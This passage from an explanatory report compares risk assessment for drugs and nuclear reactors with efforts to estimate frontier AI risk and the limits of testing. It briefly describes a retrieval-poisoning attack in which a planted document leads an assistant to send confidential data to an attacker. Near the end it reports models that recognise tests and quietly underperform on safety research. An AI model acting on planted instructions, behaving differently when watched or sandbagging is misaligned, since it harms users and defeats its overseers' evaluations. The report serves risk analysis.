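- They had to check each patient after three months, after six months and every six months from then on.
- The manufacturer and distributor had to monitor the programme and report to the FDA.

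The FDA also required a study that would follow 5,000 patients for five years. These conditions served partly to protect patients and partly to find out how large the risk was.

### How later evidence sorted the patients

The restriction on combining drugs was based on a reasonable guess that the other drugs had contributed to the infections. In 2008 two more patients developed PML, and the FDA noted that neither had recently taken another drug of that kind. Avoiding such combinations was therefore not enough to prevent PML.

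By January 2012 there had been 201 cases among about 96,600 patients, or roughly 1 in 480. Researchers had also learned much more about who was at risk. The FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) announced a blood test for antibodies to the virus, which show that a person has been exposed to it. The FDA added this table to the drug's label, for patients with the antibodies:

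| Time on natalizumab | PML cases per 1,000 patients who had never taken an immunosuppressant | PML cases per 1,000 patients who had taken one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 months | Below 1 | 2 |
| 25 to 48 months | 4 | 11 |

The figures depend on assumptions about the people taking the drug, including that 55% had the antibodies. For patients without antibodies, *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues, 2012) estimated at most 0.09 cases of PML per 1,000. PML was not a known complication of MS itself, so nearly all of these cases count as harm from the drug. The number needed to harm was therefore about 91 in the highest-risk group and at least 11,000 among patients without antibodies. Robert Fox, a neurologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told *Practical Neurology* (2012) that natalizumab "is a different drug for different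 patients".

Sorting the patients made it possible to keep a drug whose average risk turned out to be higher than the early estimate. In 2006 the neurologist Bruce Cree said a rate of up to 1 in 1,000 over the next two years would be very good news. By February 2024 the overall rate was 3.43 per 1,000, or about 1 in 290 (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025, *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*). That is above the confidence interval from the first three cases. The interval allowed for chance, but not for the effect of many patients taking the drug for longer.

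Glenn and colleagues describe a finer division by antibody level. The estimated risk is 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative and 1 in 113 for those with high levels who have taken the drug for two to four years. Doctors can repeat the test every six months, stop treatment if the level rises too far, or leave more time between infusions, which also seems to reduce the risk.

These precautions work only if doctors use them. The article *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* objected that some doctors did not test for the antibodies and that the programme did not require them to report the results to the company. The 2006 restrictions predated the antibody test, and the programme did not require the information that best separated safe patients from endangered ones.

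The alternatives to natalizumab have changed too. Temple expected in 2014 that new MS pills would mean fewer people had to accept natalizumab's risk. Glenn and colleagues report that a more recent drug, ocrelizumab, has similar benefits and a far lower risk of PML. For a patient with high antibody levels, natalizumab may now be a poor choice, even though it works as well as it did in 2006, when there were few other treatments.

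### What makes the judgement workable

Drug regulators can compare benefits with risks partly because they can measure both. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment by chance, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Nuclear regulators can't run a similar trial because they can't assign reactors to towns at random.

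Companies also expose people to a new drug in stages, which limits the damage from an early mistake. They begin with small trials, continue to larger ones if the results are good, and sell the drug widely only after approval. The FDA encourages companies to discuss their plans with it before the last and largest trials, while there is still time to collect missing evidence. The trials can still miss rare harms. If a side effect affects 1 in 1,000 patients, a trial of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no case. A one-year trial will also miss harms that take two years to develop, however many patients it has.

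A drug company must explain in its application why the benefits exceed the risks, and the FDA can refuse approval if it is not persuaded. Unlike Anthropic's judgement of its own models, the company's judgement is only the start of the review.

After approval, companies continue to report to the regulator. Under international guidance from 2012, a Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report covers new and continuing safety concerns, known and possible risks, missing information, and any new evidence about the benefits. The company then assesses the balance of benefit and risk and proposes changes if necessary. According to CIOMS, this report replaced an older one that dealt only with safety. The balance can worsen without any new side effect, for example if the drug works less well than the trials suggested.

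In the United States, companies can ask to submit this report in place of the standard periodic safety report. If they discover a potentially serious problem, the FDA tells them not to wait for the next report. The agency can respond by requiring a new warning, another study or restricted distribution, and in rare cases the drug leaves the market. With natalizumab, the company stopped sales itself and the FDA halted the trials, so the process took weeks. The process would have been harder if the company had disputed the evidence.

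### Aducanumab and the problem of consistency

Without a stated threshold, regulators can treat similar drugs differently, and outsiders will struggle to show that a decision was wrong. The FDA's approval of aducanumab in June 2021 is a good test of this criticism. Biogen sold the drug as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease.

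Biogen had run two large trials. Patients' decline slowed in one, but the other did not show this. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, said at the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

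Seven months later the FDA did use amyloid in that way when it gave aducanumab accelerated approval. This type of approval allows a company to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Both trials had clearly shown that the drug reduced plaques. Dunn (2021) acknowledged in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, a memo to the committee's chairman, that the committee had not directly discussed this option.

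Cavazzoni, who directed the FDA's drug centre, defended the decision in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, arguing that accelerated approval exists for serious diseases with few treatments, where some uncertainty about the benefit remains. Cavazzoni noted that more than 6 million Americans had Alzheimer's and that no new type of treatment had appeared since 2003. The FDA required Biogen to run another trial and could take steps to remove the drug from the market if it did not work. BioCentury's *FDA cites patient, caregiver risk tolerance as factors in Alzheimer’s approval* (2021) reported that conversations with patients and carers who were willing to accept the uncertainty had also influenced the decision.

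Citeline's *Aduhelm’s ‘Complex’ Circumstances Drove Extensive In-House Advice Process Before Accelerated Approval* reported general agreement inside the FDA, except among the biostatisticians who had reviewed the data. The EMA, by contrast, concluded in December 2021 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, which included possible swelling and bleeding in the brain that doctors might not be able to monitor and manage properly. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen announces withdrawal of marketing authorisation application for aducanumab* (2022).

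A numerical limit on side effects would not have settled this dispute, because the main disagreement was about whether patients benefited at all. Some risk of brain swelling may be worth accepting if removing plaques slows the disease, but almost no risk is acceptable if it doesn't. The decision therefore depended on how likely a surrogate must be to predict a benefit before it counts as "reasonably likely". The FDA has no number for that either, so one reviewer might accept a 40% chance and another might want 80%.

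The natalizumab patients accepted a risk in return for a benefit that trials had already demonstrated, whereas the Alzheimer's patients accepted uncertainty about the benefit itself. Willingness to accept that uncertainty is a weaker reason to approve a drug, although the Alzheimer's patients had fewer alternatives. The FDA's defence is reasonable about the purpose of accelerated approval but less convincing about the process, because the agency asked its advisers one question, got a clear no, and then approved the drug on a ground it had told them it was not using. It could have called the committee back and asked whether plaque reduction was good enough evidence.

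## Attempts to calculate the risk of frontier AI

Several research groups have tried to quantify the risk of frontier AI with methods from nuclear power and other older industries, though Ziosi and colleagues describe such work as still fairly limited. AI researchers have few trials or failure records like those behind drug approvals and reactor PRAs, so they rely mostly on expert judgement, supported by test results.

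### A risk assessment workbook for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns PRA into a workbook that assessors use to get from a list of hazards to a risk rating.

An AI model has no parts with separate failure rates, so assessors examine four categories of characteristics: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the areas of life it could affect. They imagine each characteristic at its highest plausible level, hold the others constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, such as skill at planning an attack, and from mistakes, such as misjudging a financial market. They can also examine pairs of characteristics, because some are more dangerous in combination, such as knowledge of software flaws and access to other computers.

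The assessors then trace a path from each characteristic to a harm. They can work forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards, as in a fault tree. In one example, an AI assistant adds outside documents to its store of information. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question and then sends confidential data to the attacker.

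To estimate how likely a path is, assessors multiply the probabilities of its steps. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, a 1% chance that somebody then misuses it, and a 5% chance that the misuse kills at least 700 people:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200

Workbook users only have to place each estimate in a band. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, and this result falls in the one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for economic and other damage. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, which is 4 in this example.

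The bands contain no data about AI. Wisakanto and colleagues derived the severity bands by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on), because this gave a practical range of sizes. Their reference examples for likelihood are mostly dice rolls and poker hands. Assessors bring in evidence when they choose a band. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor can use that as partial evidence for one step. For steps that depend on how harm spreads through society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely mostly on structured judgement, and they accept that another team might not reproduce the results exactly.

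The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of characteristics and for the whole system. This prevents low scores from offsetting a serious risk, as they would in an average, but it doesn't add risks together as a PRA does. Ten separate scenarios like the one above would have a combined chance of about 1 in 220, and the report card would still show a 4.

The levels are also only a rough guide to expected harm. A 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths are both rated level 7, although the expected death tolls are 70 and 5,000. The workbook is therefore better suited to finding and recording dangers than to checking total risk against a limit.

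### From a benchmark score to a probability

AI developers often publish benchmark scores, which measure what a model can do but not how much harm it could cause. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to connect such scores to harm for one part of a cyberattack. In their scenario, criminals use targeted emails to get into a large company's systems, install malware, and steal data or money. The scenario has six components, from the number of criminal groups to the damage per attack. Experts estimated only one of them, the chance that a group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware.

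The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They picked five, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it were the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve. They told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters.

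Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of these for misunderstanding the task. The remaining five thought that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If nothing else in the scenario changed, a 35% chance would mean 1.4 times as many successful attacks as without AI, and a 65% chance 2.6 times as many.

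Much of this spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use AI models well. These were the estimates for the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest humans about four hours:

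| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Expert 3 raised their estimate by 15 points after hearing from group A, and might have lowered it in group B. With only one group, the researchers could easily have mistaken its agreement for good evidence.

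Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement. They recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI, the organisation behind the pilot, went on to model whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each one multiplies four factors:

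expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 30%, the damage nearly triples to $57 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the estimate of every factor is double its true value, the result is 16 times the true value.

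The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability for each benchmark, so a full set would have been 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and reasons. To save time, the researchers skipped factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI. The experts answered once, discussed their answers, and answered again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the procedure, points out that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data are missing.

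This was too slow to repeat for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. It rose further when the researchers assumed an AI model that could solve every task in their two benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios.

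In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But the drop was partly an artefact of how they expressed uncertainty. If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $50 million, the average cost is $5.9 million. A simulated expert who gives a narrow range around $1 million leaves out the $50 million outcome, so the estimated average falls even though attacks have become no less harmful.

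Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Once the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger using the human experts' figures than using the simulated experts'. The results for the other eight scenarios, which only simulated experts assessed, may therefore be much too low.

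The human experts' estimates also had problems. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should normally be less sure of it and give a wider range. Some experts did this, but for others the width of the range had almost no relationship to the estimate's distance from the rest. One expert estimated a factor for attackers with AI at a third of the figure supplied for attackers without AI, which suggests a misunderstanding.

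Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so a developer's safeguards make no difference to the result. They also hold defences constant, which could affect whether AI appears to raise or lower the risk, as well as by how much. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that AI also helps defenders, and that its net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes including defences such as email filters in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others, but so far gives only an illustrative example, for phishing.

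### Estimating the parts or the whole

Cyber researchers gain less than nuclear engineers from dividing an event into steps, because most of their steps still depend on judgement. Narrow questions help experts picture the same situation and reveal where they disagree. But simply multiplying the estimates misses how the factors affect one another. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences. An expert who estimates the total damage directly can allow for these effects, but other people can't easily check how.

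GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, uses both approaches. Worms are programs that spread between computers by themselves, and the report covers those that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti identified the main obstacle for attackers as developing "elite exploits", which take control of widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. They concluded that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, the extra damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year.

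Halstead and Righetti also ran a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. When respondents assumed the capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti consider this a reason for AI companies to test for the capability. The respondents disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would work best, so the survey was more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding how to respond to a bad result.

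Comparing a feared event with past ones can also be informative. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic cyberattacks against the US power grid. Such an attack would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The comparison shows how far attackers would have to exceed past attacks, but it doesn't give a probability that they will.

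### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked people to estimate the chance of the final outcome directly. In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimates were for 2028, and participants also considered how various safeguards would change them, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

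The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Even if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the average toll would rise from 300 to 1,500 deaths a year.

Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which of these figures is right. The chance of that happening is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and still 86% if it is 1.5%. Some of the increase may also have causes other than AI's help with biology, because a world with such capable AI by 2028 would probably differ in other ways.

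Researchers can check forecasts about intermediate steps much sooner. In 2025, the organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to AI models affected people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the results with predictions. Superforecasters, who are generalists with exceptional forecasting records, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. This is some reason for caution about the 1.5% figure, which came from experts, although skill at predicting a trial may not carry over to predicting a rare epidemic.

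After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also converged, but this agreement is only partly independent evidence because they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the new data. They expected the likelihood of an outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. Such a forecast is useful because it specifies in advance how much a measurable result should change the estimate.

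### Are the numbers good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate fire risk from past fires, and engineers can calculate risks from well-tested physics. AI catastrophe has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of its probability are mostly personal judgements, which policymakers may mistake for measurements.

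This objection is strongest for events such as human extinction, and weaker for the damage from phishing or ransomware. Those attacks are frequent, so with better records researchers could eventually test whether a model is right. At present, attackers reveal little about their failures, and many victims don't disclose attacks.

Defenders of rough estimates reply that such estimates expose assumptions and help to rank safeguards. The studies support the first claim well. The malware workshop traced a disagreement about risk to the question of how well puzzle-solving predicts success in real attacks. Researchers can investigate that question, whereas a rating of "low" would have hidden the disagreement.

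The claim about ranking has less support so far. In principle, a safeguard that denies AI to half the attackers would prevent about half the damage that AI adds, whether the total is $20 million or $2 billion. Researchers could therefore compare safeguards without knowing the total. But they would need to know how well each safeguard works, and SaferAI's models leave safeguards out. The models are more useful for suggesting which steps of an attack AI helps most, though even those results rest mostly on simulated experts.

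Wisakanto and colleagues also argue that for a global catastrophe, the size of the harm and a reasoned case that it could happen matter more than a precise probability. Those may be enough to justify investigating a danger, but they don't determine how much to spend on preventing it. Expert judgement can't reliably distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths from a 1 in 10 million chance, yet the first amounts to 5,000 expected deaths and the second to 50. At the British value of about £2 million per death prevented, removing the risk would be worth £10 billion in the first case and £100 million in the second.

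As with a reactor, a rough estimate can be informative when it is very far from a limit. In the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, a model must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 deaths. The increase of 1.2 percentage points in the epidemic study is 120,000 times larger. Even if the experts overestimated the increase a thousandfold, the true increase would still be 120 times the limit. The forecast covers AI in general, so it can't show that a particular model with particular safeguards exceeds the limit. But it gives a regulator good reason to ask a developer for strong evidence that its model meets it.

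## Why an AI model's risk is harder to estimate than a reactor's

Engineers estimate a reactor's core damage frequency from the failure records of its parts. That method doesn't work for an AI model, and the alternatives, such as testing, have their own weaknesses. Older industries have faced most of these difficulties, especially with software, but rarely all of them at once.

### No failure record and no complete specification

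No AI catastrophe has happened, so analysts can't estimate the frequency of one from past events. They also can't calculate it from common failures of parts, as they do for core damage, because a model's billions of learned numbers don't fail separately. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

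Analysts also have to decide what counts as a failure. A generator that doesn't start has failed. But AI systems generally lack a specification of how they should behave, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the British nuclear regulator, ONR. This makes it hard even to list what could go wrong. For example, the same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a nurse or someone planning an attack.

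Ordinary software raises some of these problems. A pump wears out, but a program fails because of a mistake in its design, and it will normally fail every time it receives an input that triggers the mistake. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that engineers can still give a program a failure rate, because nobody knows when such an input will next arrive.

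Engineers can't protect a program with a safety margin as they would a bridge. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one. But a program can handle a million demanding inputs and then fail on an ordinary one, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much stress.

### What clean tests can show

Without a failure record, a developer can test the model many times and see whether it ever fails. Suppose it fails in a proportion p of its uses. The chance that n independent tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So after n clean tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than:

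upper bound ≈ 3/n

For a model that people use a billion times a day, the results are:

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone can't show that. To be 95% confident that a model will average at most one failure over its whole period of use, a developer would need to run about three times as many tests as the model will have uses, without a single failure.

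Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result for programs that run continuously. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

Aircraft software has to be much more reliable than that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Engineers would have to test one copy for more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Such strict requirements make sense for a large fleet, because at a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft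 over 30 years at about 10%.

A program still needs long tests after its developers find and fix faults, because the common faults tend to appear early and the rare ones stay hidden. In data on large IBM systems that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running. If 5,000 customers ran the same program, each of these faults would affect one customer a year on average.

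The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use. If a developer writes 100 questions and rewords each 100 times, the 10,000 results may provide little more information than 100 independent tests, and the bound is then closer to 3 in 100. Random sampling can also miss rare failures. If a model fails only on a type of request that makes up one in a million uses, 10,000 random tests have a 1% chance of including one. At a billion uses a day, the model would receive 1,000 such requests daily.

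Civil aviation responded by leaving numerical failure rates out of DO-178B, its guidelines for aircraft software. DO-178B concluded that no available method could estimate such low rates with enough confidence, so it recommended development practices instead. Littlewood objected that good practice is necessary, but that there is no evidence it is sufficient. He also acknowledged that the safety record of recent airliners had vindicated their engineers' claims. But that record became available only after the aircraft had entered service, and other competent engineers had been wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

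### The limit at Sizewell B

The British nuclear industry quantified the reliability of software for the Sizewell B reactor. The reactor's primary protection system, which must act when the plant enters a dangerous state, used about 100,000 lines of code. Its designers were originally supposed to show that it would fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed.

Experts considered how the software had been developed, the results of extensive tests, and an analysis of the code. Some of the most complex code could not be analyzed, and the tests were not statistically representative of real emergencies. The experts agreed that the evidence supported a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. A second look at the wider safety case showed that 1 in 1,000 was good enough.

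The weaker claim was acceptable partly because Sizewell B also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup. In a later article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give the requirement for the reactor's protection system as 1 failure in 10 million demands. If that covers both systems together and the software fails once in 1,000 demands, the backup can fail in at most 1 in 10,000 of those cases:

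1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

After the reactor was licensed, engineers tested the software with realistic simulated demands. Littlewood calculates that 99% confidence in the original target of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 consecutive failure-free demands, and reports that the engineers ran such a test.

The reliability an engineer can claim for software depends on the system and on how much evidence is available. A protection system with a few lines of code is very different from an air traffic control network. People often cite Littlewood and Strigini's work as showing that nobody can claim a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 for any software, but they deny having set a fixed limit.

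### AI components in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have mostly dealt with AI's unknown failure rate by limiting how much depends on the AI. The Canadian, UK and US regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) concluded that testing alone can't provide significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. They suggest restricting an AI component's outputs with conventional equipment, and having an independent system that can cope if the component fails. If the independent system fails once in 10,000 demands, the two together fail no more often than that, even if the AI fails every time.

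An AI system can affect a plant's risk without having any safety role. The three regulators describe one that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, each of which puts a demand on the reactor's protection system. In a probabilistic risk assessment, this effect of the AI would appear as a higher frequency of an initiating event.

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and found in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps. This doesn't mean that an applicant could produce the evidence they require. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that research had not found a suitable way to assure AI where a failure would have significant consequences, although ONR saw signs that careful design of the whole system might make some uses demonstrably safe. In 2024 ONR reported that no AI was performing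 a critical safety or security function in Britain's civil nuclear sector.

ONR's 2026 report describes a trial in which regulators and companies worked through less critical uses of AI, such as finding defects in X-ray images of welds. The target was to detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. A system that found all 29 known defects in a test would meet it, because one that detects only 90% of defects would do that less than 5% of the time. A radiographer would review every image in which the AI found a serious defect and a sample of those it cleared. The trial included only models that do one task and stop learning before they are used. A frontier model does thousands of tasks, so no comparable test could cover them all.

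Explaining a model's outputs doesn't remove the need for backup either. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators and companies from several countries studied AI for monitoring reactors. The participants wanted several different barriers against failure, and considered explainability insufficient by itself where the consequences could be serious.

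Frontier AI developers can follow this approach for some dangers. For instance, a company can block an AI agent's access to its payment system, however the agent behaves. But no simple switch can separate a student's chemistry question from an attacker's, so developers often use a second AI model as a filter. That model may fail on the same requests as the first. In software engineering, programs that separate teams wrote for the same task have similarly failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

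Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their misses were unrelated, 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests would get past both. But suppose all the misses come from a difficult 2% of these requests, and each filter independently misses half of those. Each filter still misses 1% overall, but 1 in 200 dangerous requests now gets past both, which is 50 times the rate found by multiplying the two miss rates.

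### Attackers who adapt

Attackers will look for requests that both of an AI model's filters miss, whereas a pump failure isn't aimed at a reactor's weakest point. The chance that a safeguard fails therefore depends on the attackers as well as the safeguard. Past attacks are also a poor guide to how often people will try, because a more capable model may attract more attempts.

If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and an attacker can make 500 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Attackers can also share methods that work, and the developer can block suspicious accounts or correct the weakness, so the success rate may rise or fall from month to month. CNSC, ONR and NRC note that attackers could also tamper with the data used to train an AI system, and they expect AI to have more points of attack than conventional software.

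Nuclear regulators have the same problem with sabotage, which the NRC's safety goals exclude. The NRC's security rules instead require a plant to be able to defeat the attackers described in a "design basis threat", which covers their weapons, skills and possible help from employees. Nobody can say how often people will attack, but inspectors can partly test whether the guards would defeat these attackers by staging mock attacks. The tests don't show how likely a stronger attack is, so a plant can meet the standard without anyone having estimated its total risk from sabotage.

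### Tests that a model can recognise

Researchers have found that some frontier models can detect when they are being tested. By 2026 they had also found models doing worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Such behaviour makes test results an unreliable guide to real use, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently elsewhere.

More testing adds nothing if a model recognises every test and always behaves well when it does. If it recognises 99% of tests, only 100 of 10,000 clean results are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. The developer may not know which 100. Developers also use AI models to write tests, grade answers and monitor other models, so poor work by one model can weaken the evidence about another.

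Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so investigators may not find a responsible employee or line of code.

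People can mislead nuclear regulators, as plant staff misled the NRC at Davis-Besse, but a reactor can't change its behaviour because an inspector is watching.

### New versions and shared flaws

A reactor can run for 40 years, and its owner can update the estimate of each failure rate as the plant's own record grows. AI developers often replace a model within months, and the evidence about one model may not apply to the next. Some risks also take years to appear. The risk of brain infection from the drug natalizumab became clear only after some patients had taken it for more than two years, and few AI models stay in wide use that long.

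Littlewood recommends treating critical software as a new program after every correction and counting only the tests run since then, because the correction may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed. Under this rule, engineers who fixed a fault after 45,000 of the 46,000 demands in a Sizewell test would have to start again from zero. Retraining an AI model changes much more of the system than correcting a single fault does.

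A good record with earlier products is also weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who has seen a development method succeed n times out of n and knows nothing else about it:

chance that the next product succeeds = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

If a developer's last ten models all turned out to be safe, the formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance of being safe, which leaves about an 8% chance that it isn't. This shows how little ten successes can establish, though it isn't a realistic forecast, because people know other things about AI models. Littlewood and Strigini think even 11/12 is probably optimistic, since a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Frontier developers intend each model to differ from the last by being more capable.

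The evidence can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. If users start making new kinds of request, the old tests no longer represent how the model is used. ONR expects companies to reassess an AI system when they move it to a different application, and to watch for gradual changes in its data, but it doesn't think every change requires a full set of new tests. Adelard considers systems that keep learning during use the hardest case, because someone would have to show in advance that every possible change was safe. Adelard thinks this is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

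Risk is also harder to estimate when many users rely on one model, because a single flaw can affect all of them. Analysts already allow for common-cause failures within a reactor, and CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that an AI system installed at several sites could fail at all of them. Suppose 100 companies use different AI systems, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. On average one company has a flaw, and there is practically no chance that all 100 do. If they all use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 have the flaw. An estimate that gives only the average would leave out the possibility of this much larger disaster.

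### What AI developers can do that reactor owners can't

In some ways a model is easier to study than a reactor. A developer can test safeguards by putting copies of a model through the same simulated emergency thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, whereas nobody can repeatedly melt a reactor's core to test its safeguards. The developer can also test dangerous situations without endangering anyone, provided the simulation is properly isolated. If it finds a flaw, it can simultaneously correct every copy it runs, while reactor owners have to modify their plants one by one.

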